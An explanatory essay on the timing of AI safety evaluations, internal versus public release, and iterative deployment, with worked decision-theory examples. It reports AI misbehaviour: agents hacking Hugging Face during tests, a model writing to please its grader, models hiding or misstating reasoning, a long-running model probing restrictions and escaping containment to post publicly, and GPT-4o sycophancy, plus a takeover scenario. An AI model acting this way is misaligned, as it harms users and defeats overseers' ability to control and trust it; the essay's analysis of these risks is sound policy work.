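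When a company responds to an accident during testing by suspending evaluations, it also stops learning about the model. If training continues meanwhile, the model may be considerably more capable when testing resumes. Pausing both, as each company did in part, avoids this but costs more. OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone now uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but said the industry needs predictable and verifiable limits on its pace instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

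An earlier episode at Anthropic shows that developers can correct a model during training with little delay. In February 2026, staff noticed that Mythos Preview, then in reinforcement learning, was addressing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to please its grader instead of doing the work. Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint, which lost three days of training, and changed the tasks. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, by contrast, it had not detected a similar tendency until late in training.

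### The argument against delaying public release

The AI Futures Project thinks that keeping a worrying model from the public until it passes its tests can make matters worse. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively recommends against delaying a public release without also slowing development and internal use.

The argument is mainly about takeover, in which an AI seizes control of society for its own ends or for a small group. Suppose a company uses a model to do most of its AI research, and that model builds a stronger successor. If the first model has bad aims, it can pass them on. By the time the company tests the successor for release, the successor may be able to hide its aims, win the argument over whether to release it, or escape. Rivalry between companies and countries would add to the pressure for release. The best chance to intervene is therefore before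 the first model begins the research.

Delaying release does not address that earlier step, and it widens the gap between what companies have and what everyone else can observe. Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, and the public still had no access four months later. During such a gap, outside safety researchers have to work with weaker models, governments have less reason to pay attention, and the company gains power over everyone who lacks its best tools. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton estimates from METR's data that Anthropic's internal models averaged about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index from late February to late September.

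A company that withholds a model from the public still faces the risks of using it internally, and it misses what it could learn from wide use, such as how often rare failures occur. Public use may not expose a model that behaves badly only when it has unusual access to a company's systems, however. Whether testing just before release is too late depends on how much research the models do and whether people can still detect a fault that one model passes to the next. If human researchers can check the successor properly, a late test could still catch the fault.

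AI Futures Notes lists several objections to its own case for release. Delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and keeping the public well behind the frontier could give defenders a head start. Public models also help rivals with AI research, which the author considers perhaps the biggest drawback of release. A delay might also make it politically easier to slow development later. The author still favours release on balance, partly because a sudden jump in what the public can use would leave society less prepared than a series of small steps.

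People who are concerned about internal use disagree about the remedy. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes banning internal use, except for safety testing, for a fixed period after the developer registers a checkpoint with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since problems with memory or large groups of agents can take longer to appear. Training could continue during the wait, because a pause would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), instead proposes requiring a model to be public for at least 90 days before it is used to help build its successor.

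Patel's rule would produce evidence that only real use can provide, but a company could follow it only if the model were safe to release to the public. annawang's rule also works for models with dangerous skills, although testers would learn less. Anthropic has adopted a weaker rule as an experiment, under which it waits 14 days before using each model that advances the frontier to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers two weeks hopelessly inadequate. Two weeks is long enough for many automated tests but too short for most uplift trials.

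### The case for keeping models internal

The case for holding a model back is simplest when outsiders could do great damage with it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave it only to a closed network of partners. dig.watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports Anthropic's view that models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. A delay of a few months does lasting good if the partners can fix important flaws before criminals get a similar tool.

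By late 2026, some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest models could ever be released safely. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debate for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some staff thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A middle option was to keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell narrower products for business, science or mathematics.

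These sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common each view is. The middle option addresses only some of their fears. Keeping a model internal protects the public from customers who would misuse it, as long as nobody steals the weights. It offers much less protection from a model that the company can't contain, because the model may still work on research code and share a network with other systems. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training and that it may slow down or hold back even to its own detriment. Anthropic gave its pretraining delay as an example. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

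A developer that keeps a model internal can still limit its use, for example by letting staff study it but not letting it write production code or run unattended. Such limits would remove much of the commercial reason for building the model. The model can also become entrenched before release, on a smaller scale, because staff who have come to rely on it may resist the limits, much as ChatGPT users resisted losing GPT-4o.

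### Where release is still the right deadline

Public release remains a sensible deadline for harms that need outside users. METR gives the examples of criminals using a company's service for cyberattacks and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction to large numbers of people. Developers rarely have the safeguards against these ready to test much before then. Other harms need earlier deadlines:

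| Harm | When it can first happen | When the developer needs the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | As soon as a capable checkpoint exists | Before training, from forecasts, with checks during the run |
| Harmful action by the model | When it can use tools or run code, including in training | During training, and before each increase in its access |
| An accident in a security test | When the test starts | Before the test, from checks on the isolated environment |
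| Misuse by employees | When they get access | Before wide internal use |
| Misuse by customers | At release | Before release, with the final safeguards in place |
| Misuse of a published model | When the weights become public | Before publication |

Effects on employment or people's judgement are missing from the table because they develop with use, much like the harms Collingridge described.

Evaluations of a single ability can have more than one deadline. A model's hacking skill can endanger the people its customers might attack once it is released, but it can endanger the developer's own network, and companies like Hugging Face, as soon as an agent has the skill and a way to escape containment. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases. Lawmakers have also taken up this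 question.

OpenAI's handling of Astra followed two such deadlines. On 7 August 2026, the company decided that the model might have critical hacking abilities and began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools internally. On 1 September, it said it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If OpenAI had waited until the release decision to assess the model's hacking skill, it would have used Astra internally for more than three weeks without the extra monitoring.

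## Weighing an early test against a late one

An early test gives a developer weaker evidence than a late one, but acting on it is easier. Which matters more depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm it would do, how often each test is wrong, and how quickly changing course gets harder. A developer that can estimate these quantities can compare the two tests with simple arithmetic.

### When a test result is worth having

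In decision theory, the value of information is how much better people can expect to do by deciding with it than without it. A test has value in this sense only if some possible result would change the decision. If a company is going to release a model on Friday whatever happens, even an accurate test on Thursday has no value for that decision. Gans (2024) mentions a similar case in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If AI's benefits are larger than the damage it does, society should keep using it whether or not it knows about the damage.

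A developer needs more convincing evidence of danger to justify changing course late than early, because a late change causes a larger loss. If changing course causes a loss c and prevents a harm H, it is worthwhile on average when the probability of danger is above c/H. For a harm of 1,000, an early change with a loss of 60 is justified at any probability above 6%, while a late change with a loss of 200 is justified only above 20%.

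### A worked example

Suppose a developer redirects whenever a test raises an alarm. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous and H the harm it will do if the developer releases it unchanged. The test catches a share s of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for a share f of safe ones. The expected loss, meaning the average over many such decisions, is:

L = p(1 − s)H + [ps + (1 − p)f]c

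Here p(1 − s)H is the harm from dangerous models that pass the test. The expression in square brackets is the chance of an alarm, true or false, and each alarm costs c.

These numbers are invented for illustration. The model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, the harm would be 1,000 units, where a unit could be a million dollars.

| | Early test | Late test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous models caught (s) | 70% | 95% |
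| Share of safe models wrongly flagged (f) | 20% | 5% |
| Cost of redirecting (c) | 60 | 200 |

With the early test alone, the developer misses 30% of dangerous models, for an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 30. The test raises an alarm 25% of the time (7% true alarms and 18% false ones), so redirecting adds 0.25 × 60 = 15 on average, for a total of 45. The same calculation for the late test gives 5 + 28 = 33.

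A developer can also use both tests, redirecting early if the early test raises an alarm and giving the late test only to models that pass. Early alarms again add 15 to the loss. Late alarms, some on dangerous models and some on safe ones, add 12.9, and dangerous models that both tests miss add 1.5, for a total of 29.4.

| Strategy | Loss if late redirecting costs 200 | Loss if it costs 400 |
|---|---|---|
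| Release without testing | 100 | 100 |
| Redirect every model early, without testing | 60 | 60 |
| Early test only | 45 | 45 |
| Late test only | 33 | 61 |
| Early test, then a late test for models that passed | 29.4 | 42.3 |

If redirecting a model late costs 200, the late test is better than the early one because its greater accuracy outweighs the higher cost of acting on it. At about 286, the two tests are equally good. At 400, using only the late test is slightly worse than not testing and redirecting every model early.

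Using both tests gives the lowest loss in each column, but how much each test contributes depends on the penalty for redirecting late. When that penalty is 200, adding the early test to the late one reduces the loss by only 3.6. When it is 400, adding the early test reduces the loss by 18.7, while adding the late test to the early one reduces it by only 2.7. An early test is therefore most useful for models that will be hard to change later, such as those whose weights the developer plans to publish.

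Most early alarms in the example are false, since only 28% of the models that set one off are dangerous. The developer should still act on them, because 28% is well above the 6% at which redirecting early becomes worthwhile. After an alarm, waiting for the late test has an expected loss of 74.4, compared with 60 for redirecting at once. If the loss from redirecting early were 80 instead, waiting would be better. The early test would then have no value, because the developer would continue to the late test whatever the result.

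Passing the early test lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 4%. Without a late test, that is just low enough to make releasing the model better than redirecting it. If the early test caught fewer than 54% of dangerous models, a developer with no other test should redirect every model, whether or not it passed. This matters because early tests are least reliable when a model passes.

### When the assumptions fail

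The example assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, that testing is free and that redirecting removes all the harm. Real tests may well make the same errors. Both might rely on the same prompts, for example, or the model might recognise both as tests. If every dangerous model that gets past the late test would also get past the early one, the pair misses 5% of dangerous models instead of 1.5%. The loss from using both then rises to 32.2, only 0.8 less than from using the late test alone. A developer using two tests should therefore make them different, perhaps by using different methods or separate teams.

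The cost of testing matters most when a test adds little. In the first column of the table, adding an early test to the late one would save only 3.6, so an early test that cost 4 would not be worth running. In the second column, the developer could spend up to 18.7 on an early test.

Late redirecting may also fail to prevent all the harm. Moonshot's data removal, for example, undid only part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's gain in hacking skill. Suppose early redirecting prevents all the harm but late redirecting prevents only 80%. The loss from the late test then rises from 33 to 52, which makes the early test better even though late redirecting still costs 200. The result is the same if late redirecting works perfectly but a fifth of the harm happens before the late test, for instance during internal use.

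The formula also assumes that the developer will act on the results. If sunk costs or an approaching launch date lead the company to dismiss half of its late alarms, the loss from the late test rises to 66.5. Ignoring half the alarms from an accurate test can therefore be worse than acting on a poor test.

A company may also have a rational reason to ignore alarms. Suppose it would bear only a tenth of the harm and the public the rest. After a late alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is 68%, so the company's expected loss from going ahead is 68, less than the 200 it would cost to redirect. After an early alarm, its expected loss is 28, and redirecting would cost 60. The company would go ahead in both cases, so neither test is worth anything to it, although both are valuable to society. Better tests would not solve this problem, but liability or regulation might, by making the company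 count more of the harm.

### The value of keeping an option open

Economists have studied a closely related problem since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, examined irreversible decisions, such as flooding a valley for a dam. They showed that people who expect to learn more should be more reluctant to make such a decision, even if they don't mind taking risks. Keeping the choice open has an option value because it lets them use what they learn.

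Suppose a company can publish a model's weights today, for a benefit of 150, or wait three months, which reduces the benefit to 135. There is again a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and would do harm of 1,000 once published. Publishing today is worth 150 − 100 = 50 on average, while publishing in three months regardless of what the company learns is worth only 135 − 100 = 35. If three months of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, the company could wait and publish only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 135 = 121.5. The option value is the difference between the two values of waiting, 121.5 − 35 = 86.5. It would be zero if the company learned nothing from waiting, or if it would publish the model regardless of the results.

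Waiting has less option value for a hosted model, because the company can withdraw it later, but waiting may still be worthwhile if the harm could be fast or severe.

Option value can also be a reason not to redirect yet. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) models a planner who chooses when to pay a one-off cost to reduce pollution. The planner can't get the money back, which is a reason to wait for more information, but the pollution does damage in the meantime. A developer faces a similar choice after an early alarm, because abandoning a training run is hard to reverse.

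Minor preparations after an early alarm also keep options open. If the developer in the example spends 5 on them, this halves the cost of late redirecting from 200 to 100, and every model then gets the late test, the expected loss is 26.7, lower than for any strategy in the table. The early test can be quite inaccurate and still be useful in this way, because a false alarm wastes only 5.

### How late an alarm might come

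The loss formula treats each test as a single event, but developers test a series of increasingly capable models and may not notice immediately that one has crossed a dangerous threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this delay. They place AI models on a single scale of danger and assume that harder tests detect higher levels. They estimate a model's danger as the highest level that any test detects, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

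If the tests are equally sensitive along the whole scale, the chance of having missed the crossing so far is e^(−kx), where k is the detection rate and x is how far the most capable model has gone beyond the threshold. If k is 0.5, for example, the chance is 61% when the model is one unit past the threshold and 8% when it is five units past.

Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, on a danger scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. If danger rises by one unit per period, the better set detects that it has crossed the threshold after half a period on average, and the weaker set after one and a half. But if both sets become much less sensitive above level 6, perhaps because nobody paid for harder tests, the weaker set has a 40% chance of never detecting the crossing, and the better set has about a 10% chance. If the threshold lies in the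 range where testing is poor, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

One recommendation is for evaluators to divide their effort between tests near the level of current models and tests for more severe dangers. Evaluators who concentrate on current models will be unprepared when capabilities jump. If they test only around a distant threshold, they won't see models approaching it and may wrongly conclude that there is plenty of time. Starting late also makes good testing harder, because evaluators have to build the tests faster and know less about how quickly danger is rising.

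This model is more useful for deciding what to test than for deciding when to act. It leaves out the harm a dangerous AI model does and the loss from redirecting. It also has no false alarms, so extra testing always looks good. In the worked example, false alarms account for 18 of the 29.4 lost when the developer uses both tests. Bova and colleagues do discuss companies that dismiss early warnings as false alarms, especially when a deadline is close, and then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal.

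### Slow adoption or fast adoption?

Economists who model the adoption of AI ask how widely society should use a technology before knowing how much harm it does, which is a broader version of the timing question. Their answers differ greatly, mainly because they assume different things about how people learn and whether people can change their minds.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend adopting new technologies slowly at first. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster"), and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. Society learns about this risk only by waiting, and the longer it goes without a disaster, the less likely one is ever to happen. Adoption should therefore begin in the least risky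 sectors and speed up later.

In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years it falls to about 3%. The new technology should therefore take about 40 years to reach every sector if it adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

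In this model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay now loses relatively little. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit.

The 40-year figure depends heavily on how long a disaster would take to arrive. If the average wait is two years instead of 20, with the lower growth rate and everything else unchanged, Acemoglu and Lensman's equation gives full adoption in under 12 years. They acknowledge that such values are hugely uncertain, that people may learn about a technology's risks by using it, and that faster adoption could be best if society can prevent misuse.

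In Gans's two-period model, people learn about a technology by using it, so wider use in the first period makes it more likely that any harm will be discovered before the second. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. A planner who thinks there is a 30% chance of harm expects to lose 0.2 in the first period (1 − 0.3 × 4). But full use reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the planner can then stop or continue. If benefits in the second period count for 90% as much as benefits now, the chance to continue safely is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63. This is more than the expected first-period loss, so the planner should adopt the technology.

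This works only if the planner can stop. If the technology were irreversible, full adoption would lose 0.38 on average, because any harm would continue into the second period. Gans also considers "lab learning", in which researchers discover harm at the same rate however few people use the technology. The effect of each kind of learning on first-period adoption depends on whether the planner is optimistic, meaning willing to adopt the technology without learning anything more:

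| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Slower for an optimist; faster for a mild pessimist |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption fits close to the bottom right-hand cell, since people learn about harm over time whether or not the technology is used, and many sectors can't reverse adoption. The case for speed is strongest in the top left-hand cell. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises Gans's view that misinformation, disruption to education and worker replacement are all hard to assess without real use, so AI belongs mostly in the top row.

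AI evaluation is meant to let developers learn about as many dangers as possible in the lab. Where it succeeds, as it largely does for knowledge about weapons, Gans's own model gives no reason to release an AI model sooner in order to learn. For rare failures and effects on schools or jobs, limited release of a hosted model can be a sensible way to learn, if the company watches for problems and is prepared to withdraw the model. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans argues for more small experiments that reveal harm while people can still limit the damage.

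In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people learn about both by expanding it and as time passes. Once its scale has grown, nobody can reduce it. The firm developing it benefits more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the best protection against the worst case is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts as it learns more.

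The regulator sets the cap where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself, and lets the firm decide how far below that to stay. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, so if it stays below the cap, it has probably learned something worrying, and society also benefits from its caution, even if the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned.

For AI evaluations, a speed limit of this kind might mean letting a developer expand training or access by a certain amount before it has to produce new evidence. That amount would be hard to quantify, because the model assumes a single measure of scale and a regulator able to enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they wrote that the 2023 call to pause the largest AI training runs looked premature, because later systems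 had not done significant harm and had taught people a great deal.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Collingridge would have objected to most of these calculations. Genus and Stirling explain that he opposed "Bayesian" methods, which express uncertainty as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives, because he thought they disguised ignorance as a number. He believed that people who feel obliged to justify a decision fully in advance tend to suppress their doubts. He wrote that the future of a technology depends on "a whole bundle of unknown factors". Horner, who applies Collingridge's ideas to computer ethics, argues that nobody can justify large technological projects by adding up costs and benefits if the consequences are unpredictable. He recommends treating every decision as a possible mistake and continually checking it against the facts.

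The objection applies less to some of the numbers in the loss formula than to others. Developers know roughly what a delay or another month of training would cost them. They can also estimate how accurate their early tests are by running them on old checkpoints and comparing the results with what the finished models could do. The chance that a new model is dangerous, and the harm it would do, are much harder to estimate, particularly for kinds of harm that have never happened.

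Fortunately, some conclusions don't depend on the exact probability. In the worked example, the expected loss is 12 + 330p for the early test and 10 + 230p for the late one, so the late test is better whatever the value of p. If late redirecting costs 400, the early test is better at every value of p. The probability does affect which of the five strategies is best overall. When late redirecting costs 200, the results are:

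| Chance that the model is dangerous | Strategy with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.3% | Release without testing |
| About 1.3% to 7% | Late test only |
| About 7% to 43% | Early test, then a late test |
| Above about 43% | Redirect every model early |

Two experts who put the chance of danger at 10% and 40% disagree strongly about the model but should choose the same tests. If one of them put it at only 1%, their disagreement would affect the choice. A developer can check in this way which disagreements are worth settling. It would also have to check disagreements about the size of the harm. At a 10% chance of danger, for instance, the late test is better than the early one only if the harm would be above 520.

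Another response is to look for rules that work tolerably well in the worst case. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds that a fixed tax on risky research, combined with a strict quota on experiments, gives the best guarantee across all the ways a firm might learn. Their speed limits give a similar guarantee. These rules only partly answer Collingridge, because they allow for uncertainty about the firm but still require the regulator to put a probability on the technology being harmful.

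A company that refuses to estimate the probability still makes a judgement about it. If it could redirect a model for 60 and chooses not to, it is acting as though the expected harm were less than 60. Stating the estimate lets other people challenge it. Collingridge worried that a precise number discourages such challenges, which is a good reason to publish the range of estimates and the disagreements behind them.

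The worked example supports, up to a point, Collingridge's advice to choose technologies that people can correct cheaply. Halving the cost of redirecting late, from 200 to 100, reduces the loss from the late test at any probability of danger. But flexibility usually costs something too, and the benefit depends on that probability. If the chance of danger is 10%, the loss falls by 14, from 33 to 19, but if the chance is 1%, it falls by only about 6. A developer deciding how much to spend on flexibility therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the probability. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* adds that anyone who applied Collingridge's criteria strictly might end up developing no new technology.

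Collingridge's argument is hardest to answer when nobody has imagined the danger. Neither test looks for it, so s may be close to zero for both, and better estimates of the other quantities won't help the developer choose between them. The developer is helped by being able to notice the harm once the system is in use and correct it easily, as Collingridge recommended.

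## Whether frequent releases escape the dilemma

AI companies that release a new model every few weeks and learn from its use seem to be following Collingridge's advice to make mistakes that people can find quickly and undo easily. Whether this works depends on how fast people notice faults compared with how fast the models change, and on whether anyone can repair the damage done in the meantime.

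### Small steps and cheap mistakes

Collingridge used "corrigibility" to mean how easily people can discover and correct a wrong decision. (In AI safety, the word instead describes a system that lets people correct it.) The philosophy behind Collingridge's idea came from Karl Popper, who held that science advances when researchers try to prove their theories wrong. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge wanted society to treat its technologies similarly and keep looking for errors even in well-established ones.

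Collingridge took incrementalism from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. It holds that decision-makers should make fairly small changes to what already exists, although these may add up to a large one. It also holds that the people likely to feel the effects should take part throughout and keep adjusting to one another, because this helps to prevent the worst mistakes of central planning. Collingridge concluded that people should avoid any decision they can't take in small steps. He later added that learning by trial and error requires groups with different interests to share power, each with a veto.

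An AI company that releases models often follows the first part of Lindblom's advice much more closely than the second. Its customers can complain or leave, but Hugging Face could not veto the tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked it.

Collingridge saw competition as an obstacle to changing course. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from 30 November 2026, instead credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Both views have some merit. A customer who finds a fault in one company's model can switch to another, which is a quick and cheap correction. But the leading models are all large general-purpose systems trained in broadly similar ways, so switching won't help if the fault lies in the approach they share.

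### The case for iterative release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but held back the full version because it feared malicious use. It published the smallest of four sizes first and the largest in November. This was a staged release, in which a developer widens access to a model or a family of models in steps. In iterative release, a developer releases a series of models at short intervals and uses experience with each to guide the next. A company can do both by giving each new model in a series to a small group first.

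OpenAI later attributed its caution over GPT-2 to a view it no longer held. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person) to arrive in one sudden jump. On that view, developers have to practise for the jump by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. By then, OpenAI expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. It also thought gradual release would give society time to adapt.

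Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who worked on the GPT-2 release, objected to this history. He thought GPT-2 did call for caution at the time, and that releasing it in stages was entirely consistent with what the company now calls iterative deployment. He also thought the new statement shifted the burden of proof and, in Fortune's (2025) summary, subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Early evidence is almost never incontrovertible, so that standard would make Collingridge's information problem very hard to overcome.

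OpenAI's Sam Altman still defended the approach after the break-ins of 2026. At a conference in November, he called them learning experiences and argued that facing reality is the only known way to make the technology safe, according to the Chinese news report *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (凤凰网, 2026). A month earlier, he had argued that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because AI's benefits far outweigh them (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*).

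The case for iterative release rests on four premises:

1. Experience with each model tells the developer something useful about the next.
2. Each model is only a small step beyond the last.
3. The developer can reverse a release that turns out to be a mistake.
4. The lessons from one model arrive before the developer releases the next.

If all four hold, the dilemma largely disappears, because a late test of today's model doubles as an early test of its successor.

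### What one model teaches about the next

A good example of such learning is from 2026, when OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model it had trained to work on its own for very long periods, and watched how it behaved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model looked for ways round the restrictions on its working environment, behaviour that the company's tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this one to remember them better.

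OpenAI also built a monitor that follows the whole course of the work and can pause it. The older controls checked one action at a time, but a series of individually acceptable actions could still lead to something nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour and missed only low-severity cases. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

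This is good evidence that developers can learn from use, but weaker evidence that they can learn about a new model from an old one. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction. OpenAI could therefore learn little from their long, clean record about how well the restrictions would hold against a model that kept trying. The company had conceded in its 2025 statement that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

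OpenAI found the problem because it gave the new model to a few people first. Staged access can therefore make up for some of what developers couldn't learn from the previous model, at least where the first users don't give the new model enough freedom to do serious harm.

Lessons also have to reach the people who need them. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model and connected its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in had begun in tests that OpenAI did not monitor, and the part of the company running them still needed the lesson that others there had learned from the long-running model.

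A finding such as "this model gives up when it meets a barrier" may be false of the next model, but a rule such as "monitor every test in which agents can run code" should hold for many years. Collingridge thought that people could avoid big mistakes by studying a class of similar decisions, even when they knew little about the technology in front of them. A company that frequently releases models gets plenty of practice at release decisions, and this practice may carry over better than its findings about any one model.

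### How big each step is

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, calls it Google's fourth model in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Neon scored 61 on the company's general index of intelligence, one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon, an earlier model in the series. If every release were like this, the second premise would seem very likely to be true.

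A release that is a small step on average can still include a large step in one skill. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was numbered like a minor update, but it was far better at hacking than K3. To know whether a release is a small step, a developer has to measure the dangerous skills separately rather than rely on a general score or the version number.

A lower price can also make a model more dangerous, even if the model is no more capable. Neon can match Carbon's score at less than half the cost per task, based on Carbon's standard prices, so an attacker with a fixed budget can make at least twice as many attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success and twenty give 88%.

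Developers can make each change the public sees smaller by releasing improvements as they come, rather than saving up several. But when a company keeps its best models internal for months, outsiders see no change for a while and then a large one.

By the end of 2026, OpenAI was no longer relying on the steps to stay small on their own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human abilities grow. People would still learn in steps under this proposal, but they would choose the size of each step.

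Choosing it requires a way to measure it, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known update that OpenAI has reversed was to GPT-4o, the model that most people were then using in ChatGPT. The update began rolling out on 24 April 2025 and was one of five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It made the model sycophantic, meaning that the model told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users reported that it supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat (2025).

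The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user, and a new reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of past answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so training on their ratings probably made the problem worse.

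This complicates the case for iterative release, because the company had collected a large amount of real feedback from use and drawn the wrong lesson from it. User feedback reflects what people liked at the time, which may differ from what was good for them.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways:

| Kind of test | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
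| Safety tests, mostly of harm by malicious users and of answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch; none tracked sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of ordinary users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off |

OpenAI therefore had a vague warning before launch. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had asked the expert testers to look for it. OpenAI chose the good scores over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. Delaying a personality update by a week would have done the company very little harm, so even a vague warning was probably enough to justify the delay.

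Ordinary users exposed the problem that the tests had missed. The rollout finished on Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and this removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday. The episode lasted about five days.

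OpenAI then changed its procedures. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a launch even if user trials look good and the evidence of a problem is indirect or rests on testers' judgement. The company added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an extra stage in which volunteers could try some models before launch. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. It later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", and said it would explain the known limitations of even minor updates.

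Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was more worried. He told Fortune (2025) that the company's own specification for its models had a whole section against sycophancy, and that he found it concerning that it had trained and released a model with such different goals. Anybody could see this fault in an ordinary conversation. A company that can miss an obvious fault could also miss one that appears only in unusual conditions, which millions of users would not report within days.

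The rollback supports the third premise for a hosted model with a visible fault and a sound earlier version to restore. It was quick enough to limit the harm but not to prevent it, since restoring the old model did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Information can also escape from a release even if the company quickly reverses it. While testing its long-running model, OpenAI asked it to improve a public benchmark for training small language models and to report only inside the company. The model got out of its isolated environment and posted its method on a public website. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from a rival company's model. The method was harmless, but a method for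 attacking software would have spread the same way and been as hard to recall as a published model.

### When the lesson arrives

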